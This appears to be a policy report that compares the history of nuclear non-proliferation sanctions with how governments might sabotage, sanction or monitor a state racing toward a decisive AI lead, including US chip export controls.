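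Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten governments are considering a bomb and each thinks it worth $10 billion. Sanctions would cost six of them $20 billion each, because they trade heavily with the sanctioning country, and the other four only $5 billion each. If all ten are sure that sanctions will follow, the six drop the idea and the four build bombs. The four are then sanctioned, and none of them disarms. Someone who counted only the sanctions imposed would conclude that they failed every time, even though the threat stopped six of the ten governments from building a bomb.

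The six governments might expect something other than full sanctions, however. The table, also with invented numbers, shows when they would change their minds.

| What the six expect | Loss if they build | Loss if they hold back | Extra cost of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sanctions | $20 billion | None | $20 billion | Hold back |
| Relief that cancels a quarter of the cost | $15 billion | None | $15 billion | Hold back |
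| Relief that cancels 60 percent of the cost | $8 billion | None | $8 billion | Build |
| Full sanctions, but heavy punishment even without a bomb | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | Build |

Lifting some sanctions does not weaken the threat as long as building a bomb still does a country more harm than good. Punishing countries that don't build one can ruin the threat just as much as letting bomb-builders off.

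### Miller's evidence

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested this reasoning on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He argues that the American threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law and Washington began to use them regularly. He asked whether countries that depended on the United States for trade and security became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after that. He also compiled a data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

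Countries that depended on the United States did become less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. The two it names, Iran and Iraq, did not depend much on Washington.

Sanctions on programmes already under way usually failed. In *Stopping the Bomb*, the 2018 book that grew out of this research, Miller counts three successes in 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea. He expects imposed sanctions to work only when the target underestimated how likely they were, or how heavy they would be once other countries joined in.

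The comparison over time is the best feature of the design. Allies had American protection before the 1970s too, and some of them started nuclear programmes anyway, so that protection alone probably does not explain why allies do not want bombs.

### What the critics say

Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debated the book with Miller in *Roundtable XI-9*. All four reviewers admired it but doubted that American sanctions deserve quite so much credit.

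Fuhrmann pointed to the NPT, which took effect in 1970, only six years before the change in American law. The periods following the two events overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Miller replied that dependence on the United States still mattered after he accounted for treaty ratification. He added that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough.

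Julia Macdonald raised the same problem about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also dates from the mid-1970s. Miller answered that export controls should have restrained every buyer, but only the countries close to Washington stopped launching new programmes. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because those countries also bought most of their nuclear equipment from Western suppliers and so had more to lose from the controls.

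Jayita Sarkar thought that the United States had made too many exceptions to have a general policy. She listed Pakistan in the 1980s, fuel for India after the 1978 act, and Washington's silence over a suspected South African test in 1979. In her view the sanctions laws calmed Congress "but in reality did little". Similarly, Andrew Coe argued that American inducements failed in Pakistan because Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped its nuclear program.

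The evidence is weakest on how the governments that held back made their decisions. Macdonald noted that Miller mostly infers their reasons from their behaviour, and he agreed that more documents from those governments would have improved the book. A country without a weapons programme may have feared sanctions or never wanted a bomb.

Miller's 2014 data also end in 2000, too early to show whether the waivers of 1998 to 2001 weakened the threat. The clearest case of a new weapons programme since then is Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, but Syria had few ties to the United States to lose. No country that relies on American protection is known to have started a weapons programme since 2000, as Miller would predict, but few of these countries had a strong reason to want one.

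### South Korea and Taiwan

Bell et al. (2023), reviewing research on American policy, list South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Sweden among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their nuclear programmes.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the financing for a nuclear power station. South Korea ratified the NPT that April and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

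Taiwan started its nuclear weapons program after China's first test in 1964 and bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that had supplied India's plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to separate plutonium. But in 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, defected to the United States with evidence that the program had continued, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

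Miller thinks both governments misjudged the risk of sanctions because they had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) concludes that a credible threat can halt a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threats all along but feared that Washington would abandon it anyway, or hoped to keep the work hidden. Chang's revelations fit this last explanation rather well.

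Whichever is right, the threat was far more severe than anything in the Glenn Amendment. Both countries relied on American arms and feared a stronger neighbour, so they risked losing military protection as well as credit. They could also abandon their programmes quietly, since neither had a finished weapon to give up. The United States had no comparable leverage over India, and it gave up much of its leverage over Pakistan whenever it needed help in Afghanistan.

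### The case for finishing quickly

India and Pakistan won their first relief from sanctions within ten weeks of testing, and ten years later India gained access to nuclear trade. Some governments may have concluded from this record that they should hide their programmes, finish quickly and wait until another country needs their cooperation.

The advice is hard to follow. Pakistan got relief from American sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of September 2001, neither of which it could have planned. North Korea has waited 20 years without any relief from the UN. Moving quickly enough is difficult too. Pakistan began its programme in 1972, and the United States had discovered its enrichment plant by 1979. A rich American ally would face the greatest danger in the first weeks. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear reactors and imports their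 fuel, and its suppliers would probably stop selling.

Miller himself worries about a different weakness, the one in the last row of the table. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for a Washington research institute, he argues that a threat works only if a government believes it can avoid punishment by holding back. He lists cases in which it could not:

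- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003.
- North Korea froze its plutonium work under the Agreed Framework, but Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits before the deal collapsed over suspected enrichment.
- Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.
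- Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions.

Miller wants presidents to provide prompt, worthwhile sanctions relief and to involve Congress in such deals early, so that the next president finds them harder to abandon.

### What governments have said

North Korean officials have argued publicly for more than 20 years that Iraq and Libya show why a country needs a strong deterrent. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry said that only such a deterrent could prevent a war. In 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, the ministry said Libya had been tricked into disarming so that it would be weaker when attacked. State media cited Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi again after the fourth nuclear test, in January 2016. When American officials proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in May 2018, its diplomats reacted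 so angrily that Trump briefly cancelled the Singapore summit.

These statements are partly excuses, since North Korea was making plutonium long before 2003. They are also about invasion, not about whether sanctions fade. The closest thing to evidence that North Korea expected sanctions to fade comes from Thae Yong-ho, a North Korean diplomat who defected in 2016. He has said that Kim Jong Un hoped to follow India and Pakistan by completing his weapons and then bargaining for relief. Defectors have reasons to tell a striking story, but Kim's conduct in 2018 fits Thae's account.

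In March 2011, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Libya's Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West. Yet Khamenei maintained a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. In October 2024, while Iran and Israel were exchanging attacks, 39 members of Iran's parliament asked the country's security council to reconsider the policy. They argued on security grounds, and they had little reason to fear new sanctions because Iran already faced so many.

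Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran developed one, and he repeated the point in 2023. He did not mention on either occasion how the world had treated India or Pakistan.

The threat of sanctions matters most in South Korea's debate over nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans favour having them, and President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023. Some supporters argue that the United States would soon forgive an ally it needs, as it forgave India. But in a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, support fell from about 60 percent to below 40 percent when the questions mentioned consequences such as sanctions. In April 2023, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in return for a larger say in American nuclear planning.

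So there is plenty of evidence that governments noticed what happened to Iraq and Libya, but much less that they are counting on forgiveness.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran belongs to the NPT and has never tested a weapon. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

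On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back that September. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that Russia and China have blocked the committee that should oversee these sanctions.

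A larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a preliminary deal in June. Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon, and the head of the IAEA said the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

The deal soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). The US Navy is now blockading Iranian ports. On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). Three days later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was still willing to talk, although its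 enemies had attacked it three times during negotiations (the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*).

The attacks set back Iran's enrichment but also left outsiders knowing less about it, because Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, though the Arms Control Association expects Russia and China to prevent any action there (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

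In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

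### Is it worse to stop short of a weapon?

While the United States was blockading Iran, Trump was trying to arrange a meeting with Kim Jong Un, who has about 60 warheads. The contrast suggests that countries with finished weapons get better treatment. A wider comparison supports this for military attacks but not for sanctions.

| Country | Weapon | Harshest economic pressure | Attacks on its nuclear programme |
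|---|---|---|---|
| India | Tested in 1998 | The American and allied sanctions of 1998 | None |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | Aid cut-off of 1990 and the 1998 sanctions | None |
| North Korea | First tested in 2006 | UN bans on most exports, 10 to 11 years after the first test | None |
| Iraq | Never had one | Near-total UN embargo from 1990, first imposed over Kuwait | Bombed in 1981 and 1991; invaded in 2003 |
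| Libya | Gave up its programme in 2003 | UN sanctions in the 1990s, over terrorism | None; NATO intervened in its civil war in 2011 |
| Iran | Has never tested | UN, American and European sanctions; naval blockade in 2026 | Bombed in 2025 and 2026 |

Sanctions on North Korea became much harsher after it had the bomb, while Libya ended the sanctions against it by disarming. The record of attacks is more one-sided, because only countries without a nuclear weapon had their nuclear sites bombed.

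But the others may have been safe for reasons besides the bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, when North Korea had at most one or two untested devices. The administration held back largely because a war would have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China. Iran had no such ally, and by 2025 Israel had badly weakened the armed groups in Lebanon and Gaza that Iran had relied on to deter an attack. Israel had also shown that it was willing to bomb reactors, as it had done in Iraq and Syria.

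Not every country with the means to make a bomb comes under pressure. Japan enriches uranium and has built a large plutonium-separation plant, all under inspection, and nobody sanctions it. Iran, by contrast, was hostile to the United States and Israel, close to a weapon and poorly protected. An attacker also gains most by striking just before a country finishes its weapon, because a later strike would come too late to prevent it.

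The two wars can therefore push governments in opposite directions. They give Iran's leaders, who already have the enriched uranium, a strong reason to finish a bomb in secret, while a government that has not started one has reason to fear attack in the years before the weapon is ready. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, and the country then spent 23 years within reach of Israeli and American aircraft.

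## What do these cases suggest about a state that gains decisive AI first?

Sanctions would probably be a weak response to a state that gained a decisive lead in AI, because other governments could no longer coerce it. They could try if the lead were smaller, but most of the pressures that eroded the nuclear sanctions would be stronger, and the two most likely leaders, the United States and China, can each veto UN sanctions. Strategists who write about such a race mostly focus on an earlier stage, when rivals could still sabotage the leader's project.

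None of these strategists compares AI with the sanctions on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The comparison is this report's inference, and parts of it may not hold.

### When would the lead be an accomplished fact?

An AI fait accompli would be a decisive lead in AI that one state secures before others can stop it. People who fear this mostly worry about AI systems that do research much faster than humans, including research on weapons and on better AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that might follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's power and water systems, but their nuclear weapons would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat those weapons too, perhaps by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting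 missiles down.

AI development has no natural end point like a nuclear test. Finishing a powerful model does not make a state's lead a fait accompli, since a rival may finish a similar one a few months later. The fait accompli is better judged complete when no rival can stop the leader's progress, catch up, or make it change its conduct without consequences the rival would refuse to accept. By this standard, the same lead could be complete against a small country but not against China, and the date of completion might be clear only in hindsight.

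The standard also limits what the nuclear cases can show. A few bombs can deter an invasion, but they do not end a country's dependence on imports or foreign loans. Pakistan needed the IMF as much after its tests as before, and North Korea still needed Chinese oil. A state with a decisive AI lead would, by definition, be out of reach of sanctions, so the nuclear cases are relevant only to a state that is approaching such a lead or has a large but not decisive one.

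### Why strategists prefer sabotage to punishment

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In March 2025 he published a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

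Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. stealing the model, or secretly spoiling the long computing run that trains it;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. missile strikes on the same targets;
5. attacks on many data centres, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

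They think a state should expect rivals to disable its project "before it nears completion". They do not rely on punishing a state that has already succeeded, because rivals would have nothing left to threaten it with once it had a strategic monopoly. If the state instead lost control of its AI, the damage could reach every country, and no penalty would undo it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics who had judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They wrote that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and compared it to American efforts to keep Iran from getting a bomb. This approach is mostly deterrence by denial.

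Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project and make it more expensive, because the state would have to protect its data centres. Building them underground, for instance, could take three to five times as long. If the state went ahead anyway, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

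An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the sabotage works. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. If sabotage stops the project, the government loses the 10 it spent. The last column adds a penalty of 20, such as sanctions, for trying and failing.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Average gain from trying | Average gain with a penalty for failed attempts |
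|---|---|---|
| 50% | +40 | +30 |
| 80% | +10 | −6 |
| 95% | −5 | −24 |

Decisive AI is such a large prize that the threat of sabotage deters a state by itself only if sabotage is almost certain to work. If it would work 80 percent of the time, deterrence depends on the penalty for trying and failing. Sanctions may therefore be useful against a state that has tried and failed, because it is still weak enough to be hurt by them. The Glenn Amendment instead punished states that had succeeded. The Symington Amendment, which punished trade in enrichment equipment, is a better model.

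The history of attacks on nuclear programmes gives less support to MAIM than its advocates suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Washington also decided against striking Yongbyon in 1994. The countries whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States did bomb could not do comparable damage in return, whereas China and the United States could each destroy the other's cities.

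Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, make a similar point about cyberattacks in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

### Could any lead become decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one state would pull so far ahead. Progress in AI might stay gradual, as it did from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in that period. China could probably steal an American model, since a model is a set of computer files and most companies guard theirs poorly against a determined government. Nuclear powers could also protect their arsenals well enough to strike back.

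Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months could suddenly become very large. They worry about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over all AI research and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a country that started six months behind would be the equivalent of five years behind.

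A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That concedes part of the article's point, since a state whose models are easy to steal will struggle to keep a decisive lead.

The six-month gap does not settle the argument, because people still did most AI research in the years it covers. Nobody has yet seen full recursive self-improvement, and the answer depends on whether research would speed up as much as its fastest step or be held back by the wait for chips, experiments and factories.

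In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib think the more important question is whether nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If one country's AI could disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, that country could dictate terms to the world. If not, the winner of the race would not "rule the world", because its rivals could still destroy it.

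They suspect that arsenals might be hard to disable. Warheads are simple machines that hackers cannot reach through a network, and submarines are hard to find because the ocean muffles and scatters sound. A frightened government could also let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically if its leaders die. These steps would protect deterrence but increase the risk of an accidental war. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help hide weapons as well as find them, so any decisive advantage might be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

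If nuclear arsenals survive, rivals could still coerce an AI leader, but only to a limited extent, because governments can credibly threaten nuclear war over little besides their own survival. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they expect an AI leader to be much freer to fight wars on other countries' territory. A rival could therefore deter the leader from conquering it, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war to make the leader share its technology or stop improving it. For that, it would need milder forms of pressure, such as sanctions.

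### No explosion and no treaty

Congress could make a detonation the trigger for sanctions under the Glenn Amendment because a detonation is hard to hide. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the result. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments would probably take time to accept that a rival had crossed a threshold, and might disagree about where the threshold was.

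Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which a country advances in steps too small for any one to justify a crisis. By contrast, they consider it a clear and visible red line when a country other than the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognizes builds nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line for AI at an intelligence recursion. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that an inexact line can still deter. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them by taking down the American power grid.

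The Pressler Amendment is a closer parallel to an AI threshold than the Glenn Amendment, because Pressler depended on a judgement about whether Pakistan possessed a nuclear device. Presidents kept certifying that Pakistan did not, and stopped only after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. A law that punished "decisive AI" would give officials the same discretion to ignore a breach while the leading state was useful to them.

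Sanctions on nuclear weapons were also slow. The Security Council took more than ten years after North Korea's first test to ban most of the country's exports, and those exports then took about two years to collapse. If AI research ran ten times faster than before, those two years alone would allow 20 years of progress at the old speed.

A state would break no treaty by building a superior AI. Its legal position would resemble that of India, which had never signed the NPT and faced no UN sanctions for its tests. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training a large AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to new dangers. The nuclear case supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but it also suggests that norms may adapt slowly, since 23 years passed between the first atomic test and the treaty that fixed who could have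 the bomb.

### Who would impose the penalties?

The United States imposed or organised most of the penalties that India, Pakistan and North Korea have faced. It can do this because foreign banks need dollars and foreign companies need American customers and technology. If the United States gained the AI lead, any sanctions would have to target the country best able to impose them. China and the European Union could close their markets or withhold materials, but neither has ever run a sanctions campaign against the country at the centre of the world's financial system.

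If China gained the lead, the United States would have the motive and the means to punish it, but sanctions would hurt the United States far more than they did in 1998. The 1998 sanctions cost it an estimated $161 million a year, whereas its trade in goods with China came to nearly $600 billion in 2024. China can also retaliate in a way that Pakistan could not. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the restrictions became part of the two governments' trade negotiations that summer.

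Sanctions on Pakistan ended mainly because the United States needed its airspace and intelligence for one war. A country with the best AI would probably benefit even more from being useful. It might be able to offer other governments new medicines, better cyber defences and faster economic growth for as long as it stayed ahead, and it could make access depend on friendly behaviour. Companies and hospitals in the countries imposing sanctions would soon tell their governments what they were missing.

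The United States and China would need protectors less than North Korea does, because they can veto any Security Council resolution aimed at them. Penalties would therefore come from national governments or small coalitions, the kind that ended fastest in South Asia.

The threat of sanctions might still work on countries that depend on the United States, since Miller found that it had discouraged nuclear programmes among them. A rich American ally that tried to build a decisive AI system against American wishes would need American chips, cloud services and military protection. But dependent countries are not the most likely to build such a system first.

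In principle, a few small suppliers could restrain even the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply of cutting-edge AI hardware is easy to disrupt, and that a major power could hold it up for months or even years. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only one Dutch company makes. Yet Taiwan relies on American arms, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally that gave way to Washington over India's nuclear exemption in 2008.

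Companies would have more say than they did in the nuclear cases, where governments ran the weapons programmes. This could at first help the states imposing sanctions, because a company with customers worldwide has more to lose from a ban than a weapons laboratory that sells nothing abroad. But a ban would also hurt the company's customers and shareholders, who could lobby many governments to ease it. Companies may also publish their models for anyone to download, as some American and Chinese developers do. A state cannot hold a decisive lead in technology that its companies are giving away, and the Modern War Institute essay lists this among the main limits of the nuclear comparison.

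### What happened to the controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, to make it harder for Chinese developers to train and run the best models. These controls don't punish China for something it has already done, so we can't learn from them how long penalties for an AI lead would last. They do show how much commercial pressure a government faces when it restricts this technology.

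Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium, and they cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. Their proposal is mainly about terrorists and small rogue states, which have little support from business. The American chip controls, however, are aimed at one of the largest markets in the world, and they have changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did | Sales to China |
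|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips | Tighter |
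| 16 November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips and required licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted about three months (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In 1998, Congress took slightly less time to exempt farm credits from the sanctions on India and Pakistan. In both cases, an American exporter of a specific product was losing a specific customer. But far more money was at stake in 2025. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, told investors that American companies were effectively shut out of a $50 billion Chinese market. In 1998, the Export-Import Bank feared for about $4 billion of exports to India, or roughly $8 billion in today's money. Huang's figure is a seller's estimate of a whole market, so it probably overstates what the controls cost.

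Huang also made a strategic argument to Congress in December 2026, saying that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He says China will come to depend on American technology if American companies sell to it. Senator McConnell made a similar case for wheat in 1998.

China's behaviour weakens Huang's argument. The United States licensed some H200 sales in 2026, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China. Beijing seems to have decided to develop its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. By contrast, neither India nor Pakistan turned away American goods once Washington allowed the sales.

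The main difference from 1998 is that many members of Congress now want tighter rules, while the president favours chip sales. In 1998 Congress loosened the sanctions with hardly a dissenting vote. On the day the November rule came out, Trump said that selling the less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*. The rule covers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad when they cannot buy the chips themselves.

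A scandal at Nvidia brought the November tightening forward. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a Chinese executive who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He says he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang denies that the president pressured the board. He also told two House committees that the White House had asked Nvidia for its donation to Trump's new ballroom, reportedly $25 million. This does not prove that Nvidia bought looser rules, but the company had closer access to the president than most wheat growers had in 1998.

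At a Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits by "putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had let him. Senators of both parties questioned him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had explained why the rules needed more inspectors, using the example of an imaginary buyer in Singapore that sends its licensed chips on to China.

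### Counting chips

Weak monitoring helped to erode the sanctions on North Korea, and it is already a problem for the chip controls. WXXI News reports that Huang conceded to the House committees that some American AI chips had reached China, which he had previously denied, but did not say that they were Nvidia's. The guidance issued in May on Chinese subsidiaries may have closed a gap that had been open for 18 months, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump's officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. If officials cannot agree on what their own rules required, exporters are unlikely to be sure either.

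Nvidia does some of the monitoring itself. On 30 November it said it would limit sales to some countries and require some foreign data centres to use its software to report where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. This gives the Commerce Department information that the UN never had about North Korean coal. But Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, so independent inspectors would still need to check its reports. Even the UN's Panel of Experts, which had no stake in the coal trade, lost its mandate when one government found its reports inconvenient.

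Monitoring AI would be easier than monitoring smuggling in some ways. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, give off heat that satellites can detect, and take years to build. It would be much harder to see what the machines inside are doing, and developers keep getting more out of the same hardware. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this difficulty in proposals to stop dangerous AI by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban. Like MAIM, his proposal works only if other countries can recognise dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

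Weak monitoring would probably erode sanctions over AI faster than it eroded those on North Korea. Outsiders could count the buildings and many of the chips, but a government that wanted to end the sanctions could always argue that the research inside had stopped.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The strongest objection is that governments might keep sanctions on an AI leader for longer because they would fear it more. India's tests did not threaten Kansas or Kentucky, so senators from farm states had little reason to accept losses. A foreign state approaching a strategic monopoly would threaten every other country's independence. The North Korean case gives this some support, since the governments within range of its missiles have kept their sanctions for 20 years. But China and Russia, which have felt less threatened, have violated the sanctions. Countries would probably differ in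 the same way over an AI leader, and its friends might feel safer under its protection than in a coalition against it.

A second objection is that an AI lead can shrink. Nobody can undo a nuclear test, which is one reason sanctions for testing soon looked pointless. A lead in AI exists only relative to other countries, and to maintain it the leader has to keep buying chips, generating electricity and hiring researchers. Even a year or two of sanctions that slowed the leader could let rivals catch up. The objection seems right for a lead that is not decisive, and it makes early pressure on supplies more promising for AI than it was for India, which could make its own plutonium. The objection is weaker if AI systems do most of the research, because the leader would then need less from abroad each year.

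Perhaps no state will gain a decisive lead. If several countries stay within months of each other, there will be no fait accompli to punish, and the chip controls will be the relevant part of this comparison. Those controls have lasted four years, longer than the sanctions on India, but the US government has twice loosened them under pressure from a company that wanted to sell the chips.
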